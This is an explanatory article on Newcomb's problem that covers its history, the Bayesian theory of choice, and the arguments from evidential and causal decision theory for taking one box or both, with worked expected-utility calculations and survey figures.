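# Newcomb's problem in Bayesian decision theory: does it have a single best choice?

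## Newcomb's problem and the Bayesian theory of choice

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and keeps whatever is inside. Some time earlier, a predictor forecast which of these the agent would do. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all this and that the predictor has almost always been right. The agent cares only about getting as much money as possible.

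| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In the standard version, the predictor's only power is foresight, so it cannot change the contents of the boxes once the agent starts to move. The only other number that matters is the predictor's accuracy, the probability that its forecast is right given the agent's actual choice.

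William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore Radiation Laboratory in California, devised the puzzle around 1960. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it at a cocktail party from a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician Martin David Kruskal, and later wrote about it in his dissertation. In 1969 Nozick published "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", which drew so many replies that the *Journal of Philosophy* referred to "Newcombmania".

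Nozick's original differs a little from the version above. According to Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, both of his boxes were opaque, and he gave no figure for the predictor's accuracy, saying only that the agent has enormous confidence in it. They make one box transparent and set the accuracy at 90 per cent to allow calculation. Nozick also ruled out tossing a coin as a way around the problem. If the predictor foresees that the agent will decide this way, the box whose contents depend on the prediction stays empty.

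The two principles in Nozick's title both look like common sense. One is to choose the act with the best expected result, given everything the agent believes. The other is to choose an act that turns out better whatever the world is like. They seem to favor different choices in Newcomb's problem, and explaining why requires some formal tools.

### Credence, utility and expected utility

Bayesian decision theory describes an agent by its credences and utilities. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A utility is a measure of how much the agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the agent takes each outcome to be. On this theory, a rational agent picks an act whose expected utility is at least as high as that of any alternative. The theory covers what an agent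 should do given what it believes and wants, but not what it should want.

Schwarz, in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, works through an ordinary case. A student wonders whether to study for an exam. Studying is no fun, and failing after having studied would be worst of all. Her utilities, and her credences in passing and failing for each act, are these:

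| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | utility 1, credence 0.9 | utility −8, credence 0.1 |
| Don't study | utility 5, credence 0.2 | utility −2, credence 0.8 |

Studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1. Not studying has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. So she should study, though the difference is small.

But the same student might wrongly decide not to study by using a dominance argument. If she is going to pass, she would rather not have studied, since 5 is better than 1. If she is going to fail, she would also rather not have studied, since −2 is better than −8. So she concludes that she is better off not studying either way. Her mistake is to treat passing as already settled, when studying is what makes passing likely. Schwarz notes that each side in the dispute over Newcomb's problem accuses the other of a mistake much like hers.

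### Two settings for the theory

The statistician Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), kept acts and states of the world strictly apart. A state is a way things might be, an act assigns an outcome to each state, and the agent has credences in the states. In the matrices that Schmidtz and Wright use, this means each column (a state) has a single probability, whichever row (an act) the agent picks.

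The student's table breaks this rule, because "Pass" has probability 0.9 in one row and 0.2 in the other. Savage's method works if the states are instead that she would pass whether or not she studied (credence 0.2), that she would pass only if she studied (0.7), and that she would fail regardless (0.1). Her act has no bearing on which of these holds. She passes in states with a total credence of 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she doesn't, so the expected utilities are still 0.1 and −0.6. Not studying no longer dominates, because in the second state it makes her fail the exam.

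Richard Jeffrey dropped the separation in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). He treated acts, states and outcomes all as propositions and allowed the agent to have a credence in any of them. The probability of a state can therefore vary with the act, and the student's original table needs no change. Jeffrey's agent weights each outcome by the credence in its state given the act.

Jeffrey's expected utility requires the student to have an act credence, a degree of belief about what she herself will do. This is because the probability of passing given that she studies is usually defined as the probability that she studies and passes, divided by the probability that she studies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* reports that Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi both objected to this requirement, holding that someone who is freely deciding whether to do something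 should not assign a probability to doing it. If they are right, the division has no denominator, and Jeffrey's expected utility is undefined.

The two settings agree for the student and for most everyday choices. In Newcomb's problem, however, it is not obvious how to carry the story over from one setting to the other.

### The sure-thing principle

The sure-thing principle, which Savage named, is a respectable form of dominance reasoning. Under this principle, if an agent would choose an act on learning that an event has occurred, and also on learning that it has not, then the agent should choose the act without knowing either way. Savage's example was a businessman considering buying a property just before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would, so he should buy without knowing who will win.

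In Savage's formal version, his postulate P2, if two acts lead to the same outcomes whenever the event does not occur, the agent's preference between them should depend only on what they lead to when it does occur. This condition does not involve learning anything.

The businessman's argument works because his purchase has no effect on the election. The student's argument has the same form but fails because her studying affects the exam. Jeffrey and, later, the computer scientist Judea Pearl stated explicitly that the principle holds only where the act does not change the probability of the event. Savage did not need to state this restriction separately because the columns in his tables have fixed probabilities, so whoever draws up a table must choose columns whose probabilities do not depend on the act.

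The dominance principle has the same restriction. It says that an agent should choose an act that does better in every state, provided that the states are suitably independent of the acts. Whether the principle applies to Newcomb's problem depends on what counts as suitable independence.

In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each column of the payoff table, so anyone who accepts those columns as proper states will take both boxes. Schmidtz and Wright give a second table with the same acts and payoffs, but with the columns "the predictor is correct" and "the predictor is mistaken". One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 and nothing, respectively, while two-boxing pays $1,000 and $1,001,000, so neither act dominates. If the agent weights the outcomes as Jeffrey's theory requires, with a predictor accuracy of 90 per cent and a dollar counting as one unit of utility, one-boxing is worth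 $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000.

So Nozick's two principles conflict. Both tables describe the story correctly, so it does not help much to say that one of them must be wrong. We need a reason to prefer one way of dividing up the states, and that depends on what it means for states and acts to be independent.

### Three kinds of independence

Two variables are probabilistically independent if learning the value of one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. They are causally independent if neither influences the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if, once the value of the third is known, learning the value of one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. People also say that the third variable screens off one from the other.

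A barometer shows how these can differ. Suppose that air pressure is low on half of all days. On low-pressure days, the needle falls with probability 0.9 and it rains with probability 0.8. On high-pressure days, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2. Suppose also that, at a given pressure, rain is equally likely whether or not the needle falls.

- The needle and the rain are not probabilistically independent. Rain has a probability of 0.5 overall, but 0.74 on days when the needle falls.
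- They are causally independent. The needle does not make it rain, and the rain does not move the needle.
- They are conditionally independent given the pressure. Someone who already knows that the pressure is low puts the chance of rain at 0.8, whatever the needle does.

As most philosophers read Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice is strong evidence about what the opaque box contains but has no influence on it. The contents are therefore causally independent of the choice, but not probabilistically independent of it. A person who requires probabilistic independence before using dominance will refuse to use it here, while a person who requires only causal independence will use it and take both boxes. Schwarz treats this difference as the dividing line between the two main theories in the field, evidential decision theory (which requires probabilistic independence) and causal decision theory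 (which requires only causal independence).

### Writing the same probabilities in two ways

It may seem that the probabilities themselves could show whether the choice depends on the forecast or the forecast on the choice. They can't. Take an agent who thinks it 20 per cent likely that she will one-box, and a predictor with an accuracy of 90 per cent for both choices. Her credences in the four combinations form a joint distribution:

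| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice: one-boxing | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Choice: two-boxing | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Total | 0.26 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

A factorisation writes a joint probability as a product of simpler ones. There are two ways to do it here:

P(choice, forecast) = P(choice) × P(forecast given choice)

P(choice, forecast) = P(forecast) × P(choice given forecast)

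For the top left cell, starting from the choice gives 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18, and starting from the forecast gives 0.26 × 0.69, which also rounds to 0.18. The same holds for the other cells and for any joint distribution over two variables, as long as every event conditioned on has nonzero probability. Both calculations follow from the definition of conditional probability, so their agreement doesn't show what influences what.

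The example also shows that phrases like "right 90 per cent of the time" are ambiguous. This predictor is right with probability 0.9 whichever choice the agent makes. But its forecasts of one-boxing are right only about 69 per cent of the time, because the agent was unlikely to one-box, while its forecasts of two-boxing are right about 97 per cent of the time. Schmidtz and Wright credit Levi with observing that neither kind of figure entails the other. They follow the usual convention of defining accuracy as the probability of the forecast given the choice, and the word has the same meaning here.

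A Bayes net is a graph that encodes a factorisation. Each variable is a node, with arrows into it from the variables its probability is conditioned on. If the only variables are choice and forecast, an arrow from choice to forecast represents one of the products above, and the reverse arrow represents the other. Every joint distribution fits both graphs, so the direction of the arrow does not affect the probabilities.

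A net with three variables can carry more information, mainly through its missing arrows. The barometer's net has arrows from pressure to needle and from pressure to rain, but none between needle and rain. It represents the product P(pressure) × P(needle given pressure) × P(rain given pressure), and the missing arrow encodes the conditional independence of needle and rain given pressure. It is natural to draw Newcomb's problem the same way, with the agent's earlier state of mind in place of the pressure. Nozick remarked that the agent's initial state partly explains both the act and the contents of the box.

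Even so, the arrows in a Bayes net represent causal influence only if the person who draws the net intends them to, and this causal reading is an additional claim about the world. A chain of arrows from needle to pressure to rain encodes the same conditional independence as the barometer's original net, although the needle does not cause the pressure.

### How opinion divides

Nozick put the problem to friends and students. He reports that almost everyone found the answer "perfectly clear and obvious", but that they split almost evenly over what it was, and each half thought the other was being silly (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*).

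Professional philosophers still split. The latest PhilPapers survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in late 2020, drew 1,785 respondents. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 1,071 of them gave a view on Newcomb's problem; the other 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. Of the 1,071, 39 per cent accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 31 per cent towards one. About 31 per cent gave some other answer, such as being undecided. (A few endorsed more than one option, so the figures add up to slightly over 100.)

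Specialists are much less evenly divided. A breakdown in the forum post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* shows that, of the only 48 decision theorists who answered, 73 per cent favoured taking two boxes and 21 per cent favoured taking one. The gap is hard to interpret. Studying the arguments may persuade people to two-box, or people who already find two-boxing compelling may be more likely to go into decision theory.

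The earlier polls collected in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* show that people outside philosophy have usually preferred one-boxing. In 1974, about 74 per cent of the 652 *Scientific American* readers who wrote in after a column about the problem said they would take one box. In a 1979 experiment, 17 of 19 participants took one box. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky made the predictor a computer program, to discourage the idea that a choice could affect the past, and 65 per cent of their 40 participants still took one box.

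In the first of the paper's two studies, a majority took one box. In the second, which did more to rule out backwards causation, a majority took both. The researchers suggest that people are more likely to take both boxes the more firmly they accept that the choice cannot affect the forecast. If so, some of the one-boxers in the older polls were answering a different question, in which the choice could affect the forecast. This can hardly explain all the one-boxing among philosophers, most of whom know that the standard problem excludes backwards causation.

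One-boxers and two-boxers can agree about the money, the predictor's record and the value of a dollar, write down the same joint distribution and utilities, and still choose differently. Do an agent's probabilities and utilities then fix one best choice? Perhaps they do, and one side is misapplying the theory. Perhaps the agent also needs beliefs about what causes what, or perhaps, as some have argued, the story leaves out something that a complete decision problem must contain.

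## The evidential case for taking one box

Defenders of evidential decision theory (EDT) think that an agent's probabilities and utilities determine a best choice, which is to take one box if the predictor is good enough. They rank acts by Jeffrey's version of expected utility, now usually called evidential expected utility.

Jeffrey, in *Decision*, calls it the desirability of a proposition, such as the proposition that the agent takes only the opaque box. The desirability of a proposition A is the agent's expectation of utility conditional on A:

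des(A) = E(u | A)

If exactly one of the states S1, S2 and so on must hold, this works out as a sum:

des(A) = P(S1 given A) × u(A and S1) + P(S2 given A) × u(A and S2) + …

The agent supposes that she performs the act, adjusts her credences in the states accordingly, and takes the average. The formula also applies to events that nobody can bring about. Jeffrey points out that a person can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one while knowing that she can't affect the weather. Arif Ahmed, the best-known current defender of EDT, states the formula as an instruction: "Do what you most want to learn that you will do" (*Evidential Decision Theory*).

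The earlier figures of $900,000 and $101,000, for an accuracy of 0.9, come from these sums:

One-boxing: 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

Two-boxing: 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

The agent's act credence does not appear in these sums. An agent who thinks she is 20 per cent likely to one-box gets the same two figures as one who thinks she is 70 per cent likely to, as long as both put the predictor's accuracy at 0.9.

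### How accurate the predictor must be

Let m be the large prize, n the small one and p the accuracy. A one-boxer gets m if the forecast is right and nothing otherwise. A two-boxer always gets n, and gets m as well if the forecast is wrong. The expected utilities are therefore:

One-boxing: pm

Two-boxing: (1 − p)m + n

Setting them equal gives 2pm = m + n, so the break-even accuracy is

p = (m + n) / 2m

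With the usual prizes, the break-even accuracy is 1,001,000 / 2,000,000, or 0.5005. At an accuracy of 0.51, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff, 510,000 to 491,000. At 0.5, where the predictor does no better than chance, two-boxing has the higher expected payoff, 501,000 to 500,000, so a follower of EDT takes both boxes.

The predictor may also be better at identifying one kind of chooser than the other. One-boxing then has the higher expected value if the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than n/m, which here is 0.001. Suppose the opaque box is full for 30.2 per cent of one-boxers and 30 per cent of two-boxers. The expected value is 302,000 for one-boxing and 301,000 for two-boxing. Jeffrey therefore calls the predictor's great reliability a red herring. The threshold depends on the prizes, though. If the large prize is only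 ten times the small one, the break-even accuracy rises to 0.55.

The low threshold makes the problem more realistic. The statistician Radford Neal argues that a predictor could exceed it with today's technology, using ordinary statistical patterns in how people choose (Neal (2026), *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*). Neal is a two-boxer, and he hopes such cases will persuade readers to take both boxes. They are awkward for anyone whose reason for taking one box is that the predictor is almost never wrong. The evidential argument is the same at 51 per cent as at 99 per cent, so someone who finds it convincing only at 99 per cent is relying on some other consideration.

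### Why evidentialists regard this as plain Bayesianism

Some writers treat "evidential" and "Bayesian" as two names for one theory. The physicist Eric Cavalcanti does so in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009), and the publisher's summary of Ahmed's *Evidence, decision and causality* (2014) refers to "Evidential or Bayesian Decision Theory". Evidentialists have reasons for calling their theory Bayesian, but the label is a little tendentious, since followers of the rival causal decision theory (CDT) also have credences and maximise an expected utility.

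One argument for taking one box is that EDT uses all the agent's evidence. A Bayesian who learns that something has happened adopts the credences she previously held conditional on it. If she learned that she had one-boxed, she would become 90 per cent confident that the million was there, and EDT uses that same figure to evaluate one-boxing. As Cavalcanti describes the causal formula, the agent disregards correlations between her act and the background facts she cannot influence. To an evidentialist, this means ignoring the predictor's record, the most striking thing the agent knows.

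EDT also doesn't need a concept of cause. Conditional probability has an agreed definition, while philosophers still argue about what causation is. In *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz counts this as an advantage of EDT and recalls that Bertrand Russell wanted to drop the word "cause" from philosophy. Ahmed begins his 2014 book by calling causality "a pointless superstition". Schwarz is a causalist, but in a blog post on the book he agrees that EDT is conceptually simpler and that this counts in its favour (Schwarz, in *Reading Evidence, Decision and Causality*). He denies that CDT needs any mysterious causal relation. In his preferred version, the agent considers what would be the case if she chose each option. The size of EDT's advantage in simplicity therefore depends on how much CDT has to assume about causation.

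Cavalcanti's further reason for keeping causes out comes from quantum physics. Measurements on entangled particles can be correlated even when the particles are far apart, and physicists disagree about what causal explanation, if any, this has. Cavalcanti argues that an agent who follows CDT and gives some credence to certain of these explanations should, in some feasible games, bet against the predictions of quantum mechanics, no matter how much evidence she collects. An agent who bets by conditional probabilities avoids this problem. The argument relies on a particular reading of what CDT prescribes in these games, which a causalist could dispute.

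### Regrouping the states

The evidential formula also gives an act the same value however the agent divides up the states. The political scientist Steven Brams described a resolution, which he credited to John Ferejohn, that makes dominance and expected utility consistent (Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*). It replaces the two forecasts as columns with "right" and "wrong", as in the second table of Schmidtz and Wright:

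| | Forecast right | Forecast wrong | Evidential expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 0.9 × 1,000,000 | 0.1 × 0 | 900,000 |
| Two-boxing | 0.9 × 1,000 | 0.1 × 1,001,000 | 101,000 |

Regrouping the states does not change the totals. For a two-boxer, "the forecast is right" and "the predictor forecast two-boxing" are the same situation, with the same payoff and probability. The regrouping therefore only swaps the two cells in her row, which the formula adds together. Schwarz shows the general point by writing Jeffrey's desirability as a sum over possible worlds, each a complete way things might be. The columns of a table group these worlds, and the grouping does not affect the sum.

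If each column has one fixed probability, as in Savage's tables, the better choice depends on how the columns are defined. An agent who thinks it 20 per cent likely that she will one-box gives a forecast of one-boxing a probability of 0.26. If the columns are the two possible forecasts, one-boxing is worth 260,000 to her and two-boxing 261,000. If the columns are whether the forecast is right or wrong, one-boxing is worth 900,000 and two-boxing 101,000.

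Causalists can also deal with this. Paul Weirich writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* that David Lewis allowed only columns that specify how the outcomes depend causally on the acts, and that Jordan Howard Sobel and James Joyce found causal formulas whose results don't change when the columns are regrouped. So this is not a decisive advantage for EDT, though EDT needs no extra apparatus to get the result.

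### The answer to the dominance argument

Evidentialists accept that two-boxing pays $1,000 more whichever forecast the predictor made. They deny that this settles the choice, because their version of the dominance principle applies only when the prediction is probabilistically independent of the choice, and here it is not. According to a review by Weirich (2015), Ahmed takes this position in his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. Many of the readers who wrote to Scientific American (1974) about the problem had made the same point.

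The restriction follows from the formula. If each state has the same probability whichever act the agent performs, both averages use the same weights, so an act that does better in every state must have the higher average. If the weights differ between the acts, as they do in Newcomb's problem, the act that does better in every state need not have the higher average.

If the states are "right" and "wrong", the evidentialist's condition does hold, because the probability of each state is the same for both acts. But neither act dominates in that table, so dominance has no bearing on the choice and Nozick's two principles no longer conflict.

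Weirich objects in the encyclopedia that dominance in any accurate table is enough to justify an act, even if the act doesn't dominate in another. Without a restriction this can't be right, because the student's pass-or-fail table, in which not studying dominates, is accurate too. A causalist has to add that the states must be causally independent of the acts, which rules out the student's table and keeps the table of forecasts. But the evidentialist rejects that version of the principle. Weirich concludes in his review that dominance doesn't provide a decisive case for two-boxing.

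Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit, who defended one-boxing in 1972, wrote that dominance loses its appeal when the agent's actions affect the states (quoted by Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*). But in the standard problem the agent's choice doesn't affect the forecast, so evidentialists need the stronger claim that dominance also fails when the act is merely evidence about the state.

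Two-boxers often put their case as a conditional. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich*, reasons that if he took only one box, he would be $1,000 poorer than he will be after taking both. This holds the box's contents fixed while varying the act. Terry Horgan argued in 1981 for a "backtracking" reading, on which, as Cavalcanti reports, the agent should one-box. To backtrack is to reason from a supposed event to what must have come before it, as in "if the barometer had fallen this morning, the pressure would have been low." On this reading, if the agent took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and the million would be there. Ordinary English allows both readings. Lewis knew about the backtracking reading and thought it irrelevant to choice, so Horgan's argument shows that the two-boxer's conditional needs defending but doesn't refute it.

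### Good news and good results

The best-known objection to EDT is that it treats good news as a good result. Taking one box is good news because it suggests that the opaque box is full, but it doesn't fill the box. Weirich writes in the encyclopedia that a good decision "aims for the good and not just signs of the good". Lewis called the evidential approach an irrational policy of managing the news.

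Schwarz's textbook illustrates the problem with an example that he traces to Brian Skyrms, in which the agent can look inside the opaque box before choosing. Once she has looked, she knows what was predicted, so even a follower of EDT will take both boxes, whatever she sees. She can work this out in advance. If the predictor is equally accurate with people who look, looking is worth 101,000 to her and not looking is worth 900,000. She would therefore pay a large sum to avoid learning a fact that bears directly on her choice. Evidentialists have to accept this result, and it counts against their view, since most people expect free information to be at worst useless.

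Defenders of EDT have a better answer to the main charge. For Ahmed, the news value of a proposition is how much the agent wants it to be true, not how pleasant it would be to hear. A follower of EDT who wants money has no reason to take a pill that makes people believe they are rich, because taking it is no evidence of being rich. Nor would she push down the needle of a barometer in the hope of rain, since she knows that a needle she has pushed herself doesn't indicate low pressure.

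In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is stipulated to be good evidence that the opaque box contains the million, even for an agent who does it deliberately. This makes more sense on Ahmed's picture of agency, in which decisions are as open to outside influence as digestion, so the agent's choice is part of the causal process rather than an intervention from outside it. It is less clear whether a real act can remain evidence when done deliberately, as in the much-discussed case of a smoker who believes that one gene causes both smoking and cancer.

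Another reply turns the objection against two-boxers by questioning their aim. According to *Two-boxing is irrational*, an agent who has decided to take both boxes expects to get only $1,000, and the only aim that could justify her choice is to get more than she would if she took only one. The paper denies that this aim is intelligible. That seems too harsh, because people who expect to lose money whatever they do sensibly try to lose less than they otherwise would, and a two-boxer can describe her aim in similar terms.

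Ahmed's example of betting on the past makes a stronger case. Weirich sets it out in his review. Alice believes that her choices are free but that the past determines them. She must take one of two bets on a proposition P, which says that the past was such as to cause her to take the second bet:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Second bet | wins $1 | loses $10 |

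The first bet is $9 better in each column, and Alice's choice has no effect on the past, so a follower of CDT takes it. But if Alice takes the first bet, P is false and she loses $1. If she takes the second, P is true and she wins $1. Ahmed thinks it obvious that she should take the second bet, and here it is hard to dismiss the evidential choice as a preference for pleasant news. Causalists answer that an Alice who takes the first bet and loses $1 would have lost $10 on the second. This is the two-boxer's reasoning again, and it is less appealing when the agent is certain that following it will cost her money. (Ahmed also argues from the fact that one-boxers end up richer on average.)

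### What EDT settles

Given an agent's utilities and her probabilities for the states conditional on each act, EDT assigns each act exactly one value. Any two values can be compared, so EDT always ranks the acts. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers, the acts tie only at an accuracy of 0.5005, where the agent may choose either. Two agents with the same inputs will therefore reach the same ranking unless one of them miscalculates.

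With different utilities, however, EDT can favour taking both boxes. Suppose the agent urgently needs $1,000 and has much less use for anything beyond it. She assigns a utility of 0 to getting nothing, 90 to $1,000, and about 100 to either of the million-dollar outcomes. If the predictor's accuracy is 0.9, one-boxing has an expected utility of about 90 and two-boxing about 91, so EDT favours two-boxing. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing only for some combinations of predictor accuracy and utilities, although it is often called the one-boxing theory.

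Jeffrey himself moved from one-boxing to accepting two-boxing as correct, and later decided that Newcomb's problem was not a genuine decision problem. His later doubts concerned the probability of each state given each act. In an ordinary decision, these probabilities stay the same while the agent deliberates. Jeffrey thought this was implausible in Newcomb's problem, where something about the agent influences both her choice and the forecast. If the probabilities change, EDT still gives her one ranking of the acts at any given moment, but that ranking may change as she deliberates.

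## The causal case for taking both boxes

Nozick thought that a conditional probability should guide a choice only if it reflects the act's influence on the state. The student should consider her chances of passing given each act, because studying helps her pass, but one-boxing does nothing to fill the opaque box. Nozick held that the agent should choose the dominant act when acts don't influence the states, whatever the conditional probabilities are. CDT turns this restriction into a general rule for calculating expected utility.

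Lewis, in *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, defends the restriction with a case that has no predictor. A person can take or decline a small good, and she may also suffer a great evil that she cannot prevent. Some earlier condition makes her more likely both to take the good and to suffer the evil, so taking the good is evidence that she will suffer the evil. If the good adds g to her utility and the evil subtracts e, a follower of EDT declines the good whenever taking it raises the probability of the evil by more than g/e. In Newcomb's problem the good is the $1,000 and the evil is missing the million, so g/e is 0.001, the margin from the evidential calculation. Lewis thinks that declining the good only avoids evidence of the evil, and that a theory which recommends it "stands refuted".

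Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, reject EDT and agree with Lewis that it commends the ostrich as rational, but they deny that Newcomb's problem demonstrates this. They point out that some other decision theories also favour one-boxing.

Another argument for two-boxing, which goes back to Nozick, involves a well-informed friend. In the version in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, the friend helped to prepare the boxes and will signal which choice is better for the agent. She will signal "both" whether the opaque box is empty or full, so the agent can follow her advice without looking at the signal, or even without having such a friend. An evidentialist can reply that the friend takes the contents as given, while the agent, who doesn't know them, should consider what her own act indicates about them. But it is still uncomfortable to act against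 the advice one knows a better-informed friend would give.

### What would happen if

Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a paper that first appeared in 1978, start from how people ordinarily weigh a major decision. For each act, a person asks what would happen if she performed it. The answer is a counterfactual, a conditional of the form "if I were to do A, then O would happen". Gibbard and Harper weight each outcome by the agent's credence in the relevant counterfactual:

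U(A) = P(if A were done, O1 would result) × u(O1) + P(if A were done, O2 would result) × u(O2) + …

EDT instead uses the probability of each outcome given the act. The textbook chapter illustrates the difference with Nazi Germany's attempts to build nuclear weapons. If Germany did have such weapons in 1944, something must have stopped Hitler from using them, perhaps sabotage, because we know he never did. If Germany had had them, contrary to fact, he would probably have used them. In the first case we add the supposition to everything we know and work out what else must be true, whereas in the second we change actual history at one point and follow the consequences.

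Gibbard and Harper's formula needs the second kind of supposition. Kment explains in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that, on the usual account of such counterfactuals, the past stays as it was until the act or just before it. The contents of the opaque box are part of that past, so "if I took only the opaque box, I would get $1,000,000" is true if the box is full and false if it is empty.

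Take an agent whose credence that the predictor forecast one-boxing is 0.3. The causal expected utilities are:

One-boxing: 0.3 × 1,000,000 + 0.7 × 0 = 300,000

Two-boxing: 0.3 × 1,001,000 + 0.7 × 1,000 = 301,000

Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever the agent's credence that the opaque box is full, not only when that credence is 0.3. If the credence is q, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000q dollars. Two-boxing is worth 1,001,000q + 1,000(1 − q), which simplifies to 1,000,000q + 1,000.

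| Credence that one-boxing was forecast | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 101,000 |
| 0.3 | 300,000 | 301,000 |
| 0.9 | 900,000 | 901,000 |

The agent's credence about which act she will choose affects these totals, but not the evidential ones. With an accuracy of 0.9, q is 0.1 if she is certain that she will two-box and 0.9 if she is certain that she will one-box. But two-boxing has the higher total whatever the value of q, so an agent can follow CDT here without settling on one.

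The ranking also stays the same if she values the money differently. The agent who urgently needed $1,000 and the agent who counts every dollar equally should both two-box, since each prefers the larger sum in both columns. In this problem, CDT therefore gives the same best choice for a wider range of agents than EDT does, provided they agree about what influences what.

### Dependency hypotheses

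Gibbard and Harper recognised that their formula is limited because there is sometimes no fact about what would happen. If an agent declines a bet on a coin that nobody then tosses, it may be false that she would have won and also false that she would have lost. According to *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Lewis thought that there is often no fact about what the outcome would have been, but that there is a fact about its chance. It can be true that she would have had an even chance of winning if she had taken the bet.

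Lewis therefore used what he called dependency hypotheses. Each is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. If the possible hypotheses are K1, K2 and so on, the causal expected utility of an act is:

U(A) = P(K1) × u(A and K1) + P(K2) × u(A and K2) + …

In Lewis's example, he can brush his cat Bruce, stroke him or leave him alone, and Bruce may purr loudly, purr softly or not purr. Each of the three acts might lead to any of the three responses, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 hypotheses about how Bruce's response depends on what Lewis does. On some of them Lewis controls the purring, and on others Bruce does the same thing whatever Lewis does. When counterfactuals have definite outcomes, as they do here, Lewis's formula gives the same values as Gibbard and Harper's.

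Newcomb's problem has only four:

| Dependency hypothesis | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| The box is full whatever she does | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| The box is empty whatever she does | $0 | $1,000 |
| The box is full only if she one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| The box is full only if she two-boxes | $0 | $1,001,000 |

In the standard problem, the agent divides all her credence between the first two rows, and two-boxing is $1,000 better in each. But this argument for two-boxing requires her to be very sure that her choice has no influence. If she gives the third hypothesis a credence above 0.001, and the fourth none, one-boxing has the higher causal expected utility. A participant with a slight suspicion of trickery or backwards causation can therefore one-box and still follow CDT.

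Neal quotes Lewis's warning that the formula must use unconditional credences in the dependency hypotheses, not credences conditional on the act. The whole dispute with EDT is about which of these to use. If the predictor is 90% accurate, the first hypothesis has probability 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing. Using these conditional probabilities in the formula gives the evidential values again, 900,000 for one-boxing and 101,000 for two-boxing.

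Armendt counts four versions of CDT, by Gibbard and Harper, Skyrms, Lewis and Sobel, and considers them very similar in spirit. Skyrms does without counterfactuals. His agent divides the possibilities by the factors that causally affect the outcome but are outside her influence. Within each possibility, she uses ordinary conditional probabilities to work out what her act would lead to. Lewis thought this amounted to his own theory if the "factors" include the facts about what depends on what. Without those facts, an agent who is unsure whether she can influence a factor would not know whether to count it as outside her influence. Joyce takes a more abstract approach and treats CDT and EDT as one theory of expected utility that uses two different kinds of supposition.

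### How the predictor can be skilled without any influence from the choice

Causalists can accept the predictor's record. In Neal's account, the predictor examines each participant before making the forecast, and what it finds may affect both the forecast and the participant's later choice.

Suppose that 1,000 people take part, and the examination shows that 500 are inclined to one-box and 500 to two-box. The predictor forecasts that all of them will follow their inclinations, and in each group 90 per cent do. The results are:

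| | Box full | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes only the opaque box | 450 people | 50 people |
| Takes both boxes | 50 people | 450 people |

The forecasts are 90% accurate for both one-boxers and two-boxers, so one-boxing is strongly correlated with a full box. But no participant's choice changed what was in the boxes. Each of the 450 people who took the million and left the $1,000 could have had both. In a causal graph, intervening on the choice would not change the forecast.

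Lewis points out that the forecast doesn't have to come before the choice. Making it first is just a convenient way to ensure that the choice cannot influence it, and a simultaneous or later forecast would work equally well if something else ensured this.

### The need for causal beliefs

A critic may still complain that CDT relies on something that is not in the probabilities. Suppose instead that an assistant watches the agent choose and then fills the opaque box if she one-boxed, but misreads her choice 10 per cent of the time. The joint distribution over her choice and the contents can be exactly the same as in Newcomb's problem. CDT now favours one-boxing, by 900,000 to 101,000, because her choice influences the contents. EDT gives these figures in both cases. So a causalist needs to know the causal structure, as well as the joint distribution and the utilities, to identify the best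 choice.

Causalists think this is right, because the two stories call for different choices. They can add that causal beliefs are credences too. An agent who is unsure whether her choice affects the box spreads her credence over the dependency hypotheses, which the critic's table omits, and maximises expected utility in the usual Bayesian way.

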